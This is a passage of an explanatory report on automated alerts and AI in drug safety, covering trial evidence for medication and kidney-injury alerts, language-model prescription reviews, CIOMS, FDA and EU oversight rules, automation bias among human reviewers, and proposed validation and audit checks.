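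Later evidence is mixed. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with a total of 41,837 patients. Alerts were associated with less worsening of kidney injury and with more dialysis, but not with fewer deaths.

### Alerts about kidney-damaging medicines

An alert that gives only a diagnosis leaves the doctor to work out what to do, so many of the same researchers tested one that named medicines the doctor might stop. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) enrolled 5,060 hospital patients with acute kidney injury who were taking at least one of three kinds of medicine.

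| Medicine | Stopped within 24 hours, with alert | Stopped within 24 hours, usual care | Effect on worsening injury, dialysis or death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-inflammatory painkillers | 82% | 79% | No clear benefit |
| Renin–angiotensin drugs for blood pressure and the heart | 71% | 62% | No clear benefit |
| Proton pump inhibitors for stomach acid | 22% | 17% | 27% against 31% |

Across all patients, the outcome occurred in 23.1% of the alert group and 25.3% of the usual-care group, a difference that chance could explain (relative risk 0.92, interval 0.83 to 1.01). The painkillers were the medicines that guidelines most clearly advise stopping, but doctors were already stopping them in most patients, so the alert could change little.

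The improvement in outcomes with the proton pump inhibitor alert seems too large to be explained by stopping the drug alone. The alert led about five more patients in every 100 to stop the drug, and about four fewer in every 100 had a bad outcome. To account for that whole difference, stopping the drug would have had to prevent a bad outcome within two weeks in four out of every five of those extra patients. The researchers estimated that it accounted for only about 11% of the benefit. The rest could come from other changes in care or from chance. *10 tips on how to use dynamic risk assessment and alerts* presents the finding under a heading that links reduced use of these drugs to better outcomes, which makes the evidence sound stronger than it is.

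### When stopping a medicine does the harm

An alert about a side effect draws attention to the harm a medicine might do, but the patient is usually taking it to prevent or treat something else. Suppose a blood thinner prevents 30 strokes a year in 1,000 patients with an irregular heartbeat and causes 10 serious bleeds. If an alert about bleeding led doctors to stop the drug in 100 of them, those patients would have one fewer bleed and three more strokes a year, but a hospital that counted only bleeds would consider the alert a success.

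The trial of medicine alerts did measure this kind of harm. Patients in the alert group did not have more pain or need more opioids after the alerts about painkillers. Blood pressure was no higher among those taking renin–angiotensin drugs, and patients on proton pump inhibitors did not need more blood transfusions. These results are reassuring about short interruptions in hospital, but less so about patients with heart failure who go home without a drug because nobody remembered to restart it.

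Alerts that block a prescription can quickly do harm by delaying treatment. In 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues reported a randomised trial of an alert that nearly blocked doctors from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with the antibiotic co-trimoxazole, because the combination can cause bleeding. Doctors gave the desired response to 57% of these alerts, against 14% in the comparison group. But the trial ended early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the two drugs.

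The replacement drug also carries risks. A doctor who sees the alert about pelorine might switch the patient to topiramate, which also causes kidney stones. Similarly, a false record of a penicillin allergy can lead a doctor to choose a less effective antibiotic.

### Using AI to filter alerts

Machine learning can reduce the number of alerts by using details that simple rules leave out. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods that use information such as whether the patient has tolerated the drug before and how severe an earlier reaction was.

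Some systems replace the rules instead. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* reports that MedGuard, which compares prescriptions with the patient's diagnoses, raised alerts on 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions, and that doctors accepted 56.55% of the alerts. That is far higher than most rule-based systems achieve. But doctors sometimes accepted an alert by adding a missing diagnosis to the record, which may improve the record without making the patient safer.

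*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* describes MedAware, a commercial system used at Sheba Medical Center in Israel, favourably. It produced almost 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rules and "caused over 8 times as many prescribing changes". The second figure almost certainly means changes per alert. If so, replacing a hospital's old rules with MedAware would reduce the total number of prescribing changes caused by alerts by about 90%. Many of the lost changes may have been pointless, but others may have prevented harm.

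Alert and acceptance rates don't measure how many dangerous prescriptions went through without a warning, and good counts of wrongly suppressed alerts are scarce. The risk of wrongly suppressing alerts is greatest when developers train a filter to predict which alerts doctors will override and hide them. Suppose that doctors override 900 of 1,000 alerts and that 40 of those overrides are mistakes. A filter that predicted overrides perfectly would hide all 40 of those alerts. If it learned each doctor's habits separately, a doctor who overrode every alert would eventually stop receiving them.

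Evidence about the patient is a better guide to whether an alert is correct than the doctor's response to it. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, from January 2026, uses statements that a patient has tolerated a drug to find false allergy alerts. Some systems could also correct the allergy record. That would prevent the same false alert elsewhere, but a wrong correction would remove a valid warning everywhere.

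A hospital can test a filter by running it silently while doctors still see every alert, then asking pharmacists to review a sample of the alerts it would have hidden. The sample has to be large. If pharmacists review 300 of these alerts and find none that mattered, the true share that matter could still be about 1%, by the rule of three. In a hospital that hides 10,000 alerts a month, that would be 100 important warnings hidden each month.

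### Language models that check prescriptions

A language model can read a patient's whole record and look for problems that nobody has written a rule for. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on the coded records of 277 patients in north-west England. An experienced clinician then graded the model's output.

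The model flagged every patient who had a problem and correctly cleared 83.1% of those who did not. But it both identified all the problems and proposed the right action in only 46.9% of patients. It made about six errors of context for every factual error, so better drug knowledge would not fix most of its errors. The context errors included applying standard guidelines without adjusting them to the patient and giving confident answers when the record was ambiguous.

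The perfect sensitivity may also be an overestimate. The clinician saw the model's findings while judging what it had missed, which could have steered that judgement towards the same problems. Neither the model nor the clinician had the free-text notes, where a doctor might have explained an unusual prescription.

Models may do better as assistants. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked two junior pharmacists to review 213 prescriptions at another Shanghai hospital, with and without a model running on the hospital's own server. The pharmacists found 34 of the 62 inappropriate prescriptions without the model and 61 with it. Average review time fell from 2.33 to 1.12 minutes.

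The pharmacists did not simply accept the model's answers. They wrongly flagged five of the 151 appropriate prescriptions when working with the model, while the model alone wrongly flagged 15. Giving the model each drug's package insert cut the share of prescriptions with a false statement in the model's review from 19.7% to 4.7%.

Of the 62 inappropriate prescriptions, 51 involved a drug that did not suit the recorded diagnosis. At the eye, ear, nose and throat hospital, doctors went ahead with 98% of the prescriptions that software flagged for this reason. A model that is good at finding such mismatches might therefore have little effect on what doctors prescribe. None of the test prescriptions contained a significant drug interaction or a confirmed contraindication, so the study did not measure how well the model finds those more dangerous errors.

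*Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also found that a model and a clinician together detected more medication errors than either did alone. Evidence from working clinics is rarer. In a trial of 39,849 visits in Nairobi, clinicians with access to a GPT-4o-based safety check made 13% fewer treatment errors, but the differences in how patients reported feeling were small and could have been due to chance.

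### Predicting eye damage from hydroxychloroquine

Hydroxychloroquine, a treatment for lupus and rheumatoid arthritis, can damage the retina. The damage may be permanent by the time a doctor diagnoses it, but stopping the drug too early deprives the patient of a useful treatment. CIOMS uses this problem to illustrate AI that predicts a known side effect in an individual patient.

In the most recent study it describes, Woodward-Court and colleagues trained a neural network on cross-sectional retinal scans from 409 patients, 171 of whom had the damage, at five clinical locations. The network detected all the cases in the test from scans taken an average of 221 days before the clinical diagnosis, with a specificity of 98.3%. In eyes that later developed the damage, the network detected it an average of 2.74 years before doctors diagnosed it.

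About 94% of the network's positive results were correct, but the published figures imply that roughly 22% of the test group had the damage. If the network performed equally well in a clinic where 2% of patients had it, only about 55% of its positive results would be correct. Doctors who stopped the drug after every positive scan would then be stopping it for almost as many patients without the damage as with it. They would do better to follow up a positive result with further eye tests.

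The network also needs testing on more varied patients. Most participants were women, Asian patients were under-represented, and studies of this kind often exclude people with other retinal diseases, such as damage from diabetes. All the studies that CIOMS describes looked back at existing records, and none reported routine use in a clinic. A forward-looking trial would have to follow many patients for years because the damage is rare and slow to develop. If the trial succeeded, the network could help some patients stop the drug before they lost vision and give others more confidence to keep taking it.

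## What oversight should come before an automated signal or alert prompts action?

The fullest guidance on using AI in drug safety is the CIOMS report, which appeared on 4 December 2025, according to CIOMS's *Working Group XIV* page. Regulators, companies and academics agreed on its text, which has no legal force. It sets out seven principles:

- **Risk-based approach:** check a system more strictly where its errors could do more harm.
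- **Human oversight:** people define the system's task, watch its performance and correct it.
- **Validity and robustness:** show that it works well enough under realistic conditions, and keeps working when the data vary.
- **Transparency:** disclose where AI is in use, how someone tested it and what errors it makes.
- **Data privacy:** protect patients' information during development as well as use.
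- **Fairness and equity:** check that it works for all the groups of patients it will affect.
- **Governance and accountability:** name the people who answer for it.

The first principle determines how strictly to apply the others. CIOMS bases the level of risk on whether an error in the decision could seriously harm people and whether the system runs unchecked or works with a person. A program that looks for duplicates in a huge database will miss some, usually with little effect on patients. Late detection of a serious harm from a product that millions take is much rarer but could be disastrous.

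### The risk matrix and forms of oversight

CIOMS also reproduces an FDA matrix for rating the risk of using a model. Experts separately rate decision consequence, which is how much harm a wrong decision could do, and model influence, which is how much the model's output counts compared with the other evidence. The risk rises with either.

Suppose a model scores the flag for kidney stones with pelorine, the fictional migraine tablet. Letting software close every flag with a low score, with nobody reading the cases, is much riskier than having a reviewer read them and treat the score as one clue among several. The model is equally accurate in both arrangements, and missing a real side effect would do the same harm, but the model has complete influence in the first and little in the second.

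Canada's federal departments must complete an algorithmic impact assessment before they put an automated decision system into use. The assessment has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about precautions, worth up to 75. The result puts the system in one of four levels. Points make systems easier to compare, but a system can have a low total despite one alarming answer.

CIOMS describes three forms of human oversight:

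- **Human-in-the-loop:** the decision results from a person and a machine working together, as when a reviewer decides on a flag after reading a model's summary.
- **Human-on-the-loop:** the machine decides or returns a result and a person checks it, as when staff inspect a sample of merged reports.
- **Human-in-command:** people decide whether to use the system at all, and can override it or switch it off.

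An organisation that wants no person to review or monitor a system's output should justify this with a risk assessment. CIOMS suggests starting with frequent human checks and reducing them as evidence of good performance builds up. If performance then declines, the organisation can return to full review, retrain the model or stop using it.

### Binding rules in Europe

European pharmacovigilance law applies regardless of the tools a company uses. Directive 2001/83/EC requires each company to run a safety monitoring system and to have a qualified person permanently responsible for it. Implementing Regulation 520/2012 sets out the steps of signal management and requires EMA and national regulators to keep an audit trail showing how they detected signals in EudraVigilance and how they assessed the ones they validated. Neither law sets an acceptable error rate for software.

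EMA's guidelines on signal management explain how to meet these duties. The guidelines are advisory, but inspectors use them to judge companies. EMA's 2024 reflection paper on AI is also advisory and leaves companies responsible for validating and monitoring the models they use in drug safety.

The EU AI Act is binding, but its strictest duties cover only high-risk systems. These duties include risk management, good training and test data, automatic logging, human oversight and adequate accuracy. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

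The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment and the triage of emergency patients, but not drug safety surveillance. Clinical alerts can still be high-risk if the software that produces them is a medical device. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software is a medical device if it checks a patient's data for drug interactions, contraindications and excessive doses. Such software usually needs an outside assessment before sale, and under the Act as adopted in 2024, that requirement makes any AI in it high-risk. A simple alert that follows rules written entirely by people may not count as AI.

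An AI model that dismisses signals about a drug taken by millions probably does not have to meet the duties for high-risk systems, even though a model that sends alerts in one hospital may have to. CIOMS advises organisations to assess each system separately, with legal advice where necessary.

### Rules and advice in the United States

US law requires companies to have written procedures for receiving, evaluating and reporting side effects, and to report serious unexpected ones within 15 days. Using AI doesn't relax these duties. In April 2026, FDA sent a warning letter to a drug manufacturer that had used AI to write specifications and production procedures. When inspectors found gaps, company representatives said the AI had not told them about the requirements, according to Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts* (2026). The letter concerned manufacturing, but FDA would probably not accept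 the same excuse from a company that missed a reporting deadline.

In January 2025, FDA published draft guidance on showing that an AI model is credible. As Citeline's *Artificial Intelligence* explains, it covers models that support regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Its seven steps might apply to pelorine like this:

1. **Define the question.** Does pelorine cause more kidney stones than a comparable drug?
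2. **Define the context of use.** A language model will find kidney stones in clinical notes, and analysts will combine its results with diagnosis codes.
3. **Assess the model's risk** with the matrix.
4. **Plan how to establish credibility,** including the test data, the measures and the results that would be good enough.
5. **Carry out the plan.**
6. **Document the results** and any departures from the plan.
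7. **Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.** If not, the company can add other evidence to reduce the model's influence, test it more rigorously, add controls, change the model or abandon the use.

In one FDA example, a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect, and which stay under observation. FDA rates this use as high-risk because the model has great influence over the decision and an error could kill someone.

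In July 2026, Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* still listed the guidance as awaiting its final version. Even the final version would only be a recommendation. The draft excludes AI that only makes a company's work more efficient and doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study. A company would find it hard to argue that this exclusion covers its duplicate-removal tool, because removing reports changes the counts people use to look for harms.

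The draft is addressed to companies, so it doesn't cover FDA's own software. In an April 2025 memorandum, the White House told federal agencies to test, monitor and provide human oversight of "high-impact" AI, defined as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency could say that a tool that only ranks signals is not a principal basis for any decision, even if nobody reads the lowest-ranked signals.

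On 14 January 2026, FDA (2026) and EMA released ten joint principles for AI across a medicine's life cycle. The principles, listed in EIN Presswire's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development*, overlap heavily with CIOMS's and include a clear context of use, expertise from several fields, documented data and management of a model throughout its life. In *EMA And FDA Align On Good AI Practice In Drug Development* (2026), the law firm Jones Day gives signal detection as one possible application but notes that following the principles is voluntary.

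Clinical alerts come under different US rules. A 2016 law exempts some decision software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals from a device. It must use medical information to support recommendations to a health professional, who must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently. A model that showed a doctor only a risk score, without the reasons for it, would have difficulty meeting this last condition. FDA's guidance on the exemption, revised in January 2026, is advisory. FDA has treated ordinary warnings about drug interactions and allergies as exempt, so the same alert can be a medical device in Europe but not in the United States.

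| Use | Binding rules | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| A company merges duplicates, or ranks or dismisses signals | Drug safety law in the EU and US | No required error rate or test for the software |
| A regulator does the same | EU audit trail; US policy on high-impact AI | Unclear whether US policy covers tools that only rank |
| A hospital sends clinical alerts | Device law, and the AI Act's high-risk duties for many AI systems in the EU | Many US alerts are exempt from device rules |

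### The effect of FDA's leadership changes

Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that three leaders of FDA's AI plans have left: the commissioner Marty Makary, the chief AI officer Jeremy Walsh and the acting chief information officer Sridhar Mantha. FDA's reported AI uses had risen by 148% between 2024 and 2025. Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner, said that AI remained a top priority, but Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official, said it was unclear who now led the agency-wide work.

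The departures did not change any legal duty, but they could delay the final guidance, and they make it harder to tell who is responsible for FDA's own tools. In November 2026, FDA called a regulatory framework for AI a key priority. According to RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (2026), new entries on the drug centre's agenda include guidance on checking AI-based software in manufacturing and clinical investigations. A separate entry covers electronic submission of safety reports.

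### Is a human reviewer enough?

Wu and colleagues at FDA conclude that final decisions must remain under human oversight, and Omachonu and colleagues want clinicians and regulators to keep making the decisions about causation and regulation. This establishes who is responsible, but that person can still miss errors, and a reviewer who approves everything leaves the model with as much influence as it would have with no reviewer.

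Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), David Lyell and colleagues tested for it in 120 medical students using a simulated prescribing system. In simple cases, correct alerts reduced the number of prescribing errors that students missed by 38%. When the system wrongly gave no alert, students missed 33% more errors than they did with no alert system. They apparently took the lack of an alert as a sign that the prescription was safe.

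Wrong advice can also change a correct decision. Kate Goddard and colleagues, in *Automation bias* (2014), asked 26 British GPs to prescribe for 20 invented patients, then showed them advice that was sometimes wrong. After seeing it, the GPs changed a wrong prescription to a right one in 13.1% of cases and a right one to a wrong one in 5.2%. Their prescribing improved overall, but such advice could still do more harm than good if the errors it causes are more dangerous than the ones it prevents.

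Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

The evidence on workload is mixed. In a 1993 flight simulation by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, people who had two other tasks caught only about a third of an automatic system's failures when its reliability stayed constant. They caught about four-fifths when its reliability varied, and nearly all when monitoring was their only task. But in Lyell's experiment, interruptions and more complex cases made no difference to automation bias. A lighter workload may therefore reduce the problem without eliminating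 it.

Accurate software creates another difficulty, because people are more likely to miss rare errors. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched images for a target object. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If software makes 1,000 errors in 100,000 decisions and reviewers miss 30% of them, 300 errors remain even though somebody has checked every decision.

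Explanations of a model's output are a weak safeguard against its errors. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested them with 457 US clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). Without AI, the clinicians diagnosed 73% of cases correctly. A good model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. CIOMS also warns that explanation methods offer only plausible hypotheses about how a model reached its answer.

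None of these experiments involved safety reviewers, and CIOMS says little testing has been done of people and AI working together in drug safety. Reviewers might do better, since they have more time than a doctor with a waiting patient. But they read long runs of harmless reports, where errors are easy to miss. The pharmacists who reviewed prescriptions with a language model in Shanghai show that people can correct a model's mistakes, so the aim should be to find the conditions in which they do.

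### What makes human review effective

Reviewers need enough time to look at the evidence. The unnamed regulator in CIOMS's example receives about 8,000 new reports a day. Three people who each spent seven hours a day checking the software's decisions would have about nine seconds per report. They would do better to spend ten minutes on each of the 126 reports that matter most.

Reviewers also need evidence that doesn't come from the model. They should read the original report, because an AI summary may leave out a decisive fact. For at least a sample of cases, they should record their own judgement before seeing the model's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the design made them think before accepting it, for example by asking for their own answer first. People liked these designs least, so an agency can't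 choose a design on staff preference alone.

Reviewers must be able to reject a system's output. CIOMS says that safety staff should feel able to challenge it, but should also consider that an unexpected result may be right. Managers can easily discourage such challenges. If staff must write a justification to reject the software's answer but can accept it with one click, they will accept it when they are tired. A daily target for closed cases has the same effect. CIOMS's working group warned at the outset that automation aimed only at efficiency and financial targets could eliminate the value that people add.

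Finally, oversight should include measuring how well people perform when they use the model. A fair test gives the same cases to people alone, the model alone and people using the model. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, compared such results across 106 experiments. On average, people using AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better when people alone were more accurate than the AI, presumably because they could tell when to overrule it.

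The testers should have the same qualifications as the staff who will use the system. After launch, a manager can plant known errors among the model's outputs in a training copy of the system. CIOMS suggests this as a defence against automation bias. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, their estimated catch rate is 70%. Seeing errors more often may also keep reviewers alert.

### Six checks for each use

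CIOMS offers general principles because detailed instructions would soon be out of date. An agency or hospital still has to turn those principles into procedures. The scheme below is one way to do that. Its numerical limits are examples, and no regulator has set them. A silent trial means running the software on live data without letting its output affect anything.

| | Merging duplicates | Ranking signals | Dismissing signals | Sending clinical alerts |
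|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Validation** | Hand-checked pairs from many countries and product types | Past harms, using only the reports available before regulators recognised them | Past harms, plus planted ones | Patient records from the hospital that will use it |
| **Silent trial** | Software suggests merges, but every report stays in the counts | Staff keep the old order while analysts compare it with the new one | Staff read every flag that the software would have closed | Software records alerts without showing them to doctors |
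| **Named decision-maker** | Head of data quality | Head of signal detection | A senior safety physician | Medication safety lead for the alert; prescriber for the patient |
| **Log** | Both original reports, the match score and the software version | Each flag's rank and the date someone read it | The reason, the evidence and who approved the closure | What the doctor saw and did, and what happened to the patient |
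| **Drift check** | Monthly sample of merges from each country | Monthly random sample of low-ranked flags | Monthly random sample of closed flags | Daily alert counts and monthly patient outcomes |
| **Stopping rule** | More than 5% of sampled merges in any country are false | A signal later confirmed as serious had gone unread because of its low rank | The software wrongly closes one serious signal | Alerts double without explanation, or an alert delays urgent treatment |

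Stopping doesn't have to mean abandoning the software. It means that staff go back to the previous procedure until they understand the failure.

High accuracy means almost nothing for a program that merges duplicate reports. CIOMS gives the example of a database with a million reports, a tenth of which have a duplicate. Only about one random pair in ten million is a match, so a program that never found a duplicate would be right 99.99999% of the time. In Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *How to use artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance, part 2*, Niklas Norén predicts that many buyers of AI will be disappointed for reasons like this, and recommends piloting it on one's own data.

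Known duplicates are also a biased test of duplicate-detection software. If a simple rule found them, they are probably the easy ones, and the software's sensitivity will look better than it is. Checking a random sample of the software's own matches gives an unbiased estimate of its positive predictive value, but staff have to repeat the check whenever the model changes. The software can suggest doubtful matches if a person will review them, but it needs a stricter threshold if it merges reports automatically. Keeping both original reports lets staff undo a mistaken merge.

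A system that ranks flags instead of dismissing them still effectively dismisses those that reviewers don't have time to reach. If there are 1,000 flags a month and reviewers have time for 300, the other 700 go unreviewed. Validation should therefore count how many past harms would have ranked in the top 300. After launch, reviewers could use 30 of their 300 places for flags drawn at random from the rest, to see what they would otherwise miss.

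Dismissing signals needs the strictest checks of the three database uses, because nothing prompts anyone to correct a wrong dismissal. Software should close a flag only for a reason that a person can verify, such as every report concerning the same patient. It should never close a flag on its own for an event on EMA's list of designated medical events. A closure should also expire when new reports arrive, since a fifth case may change how the first four should be interpreted. The physician who approves closures needs to read some of the cases rather than approve a batch of 200 unread.

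A silent trial of clinical alerts raises an ethical problem because the software may identify a dangerous prescription without warning the doctor who wrote it. A pharmacist should therefore monitor the hidden alerts, step in when a patient is in immediate danger and record each intervention so that analysts can allow for it. A silent trial also can't show how doctors will respond to an alert. The kidney injury trials showed that a correct alert doesn't necessarily help patients, so an alert that interrupts or blocks treatment should go through a randomised trial before wide use. An independent reviewer should examine the results during that trial and be able to stop it early if the alert delays treatment, as the warfarin alert did.

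All four uses need protection against drift, a change in performance over time. A supplier may update a model without telling its customers, so Norén suggests freezing the version in critical systems and letting the agency decide when it changes. Even a frozen model can get worse if the data change, for example when a new vaccine brings in reports from different people. CIOMS suggests rerunning a fixed set of cases with known answers after each update. That would detect a change in the model but not in the incoming reports, so the monthly samples are also necessary. Generative models can give different answers to the same question, so each case should be run through the model more than once.

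### The limits of an audit

Suppose software has discarded 100,000 flags, and an auditor reads 300 of them at random and finds no mistakes. By the rule of three, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, or about 1,000 wrongly discarded flags. To lower that limit to ten, the auditor would have to read about 30,000 discarded flags and find no mistakes.

The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every error they read. If they catch only 70%, the limit rises to about 1.4%, or roughly 1,400 flags.

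Even if only 1% of discarded flags are real harms, they can be a large share of all the real harms flagged, because few flags are real harms in the first place. In the earlier example, the AI filter discarded 1,812 flags, of which 16 (0.9%) were real harms. Those 16 were a tenth of the 160 real harms that the algorithm had flagged. An auditor who checked a random sample of 300 discards would have about a 5% chance of finding none of the 16, and would then have no reason to suspect a problem.

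An agency can do better by concentrating on the most serious discards. If 2,000 of the 100,000 discards concern fatal or other very serious events, staff can read all 2,000 and sample the rest. Auditors may still misjudge some of the serious cases, but only the milder ones are left with sampling uncertainty. Staff can also plant harms in the data to measure the software's sensitivity directly.

### Do these checks delay warnings?

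The main objection to such checks is that people may be harmed during them. Suppose a new ranking tool would let an agency find one real harm two months sooner if it were used during a six-month silent trial. If the drug injures ten people a month, waiting leads to 20 more injuries. But a hidden fault in the tool might delay detection of a similar signal by a year, leading to 120 more injuries. The trial is then worthwhile if its chance of preventing that year-long delay is more than 20/120, or about 17%.

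During the silent trial, the agency can reduce the harm from waiting by having one person read the tool's top ten flags each week and pass on anything urgent. The old procedure continues, so the trial doesn't delay any signal the agency would have found without the tool.

Most of the checks apply to the software rather than to each signal. Once the software has passed them, a new signal can go to a reviewer the same day. What evidence a regulator needs before warning the public or withdrawing a drug is a separate question.

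Norén warns against overdoing the checks. He points out that agencies already rely on people whose judgements vary, and that they don't repeat their whole quality control process whenever someone new joins. This is a good argument for light checks on a tool that drafts a search query or suggests a code that a person will confirm. It is weaker for software that makes the same mistake in thousands of cases, because a new employee's mistakes would affect far fewer.

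How thoroughly software is checked before use can depend on how much harm its errors could cause. Software that only adds flags to a reviewer's list can start after a short pilot, because at worst it is likely to waste time, provided that the extra flags don't distract reviewers from better ones. Software that removes flags, merges reports automatically or blocks a prescription should wait for the full set of checks. In an emergency such as a mass vaccination campaign, an agency can run a new detector alongside the old one from the first day and have people review the flags on which the two detectors differ.
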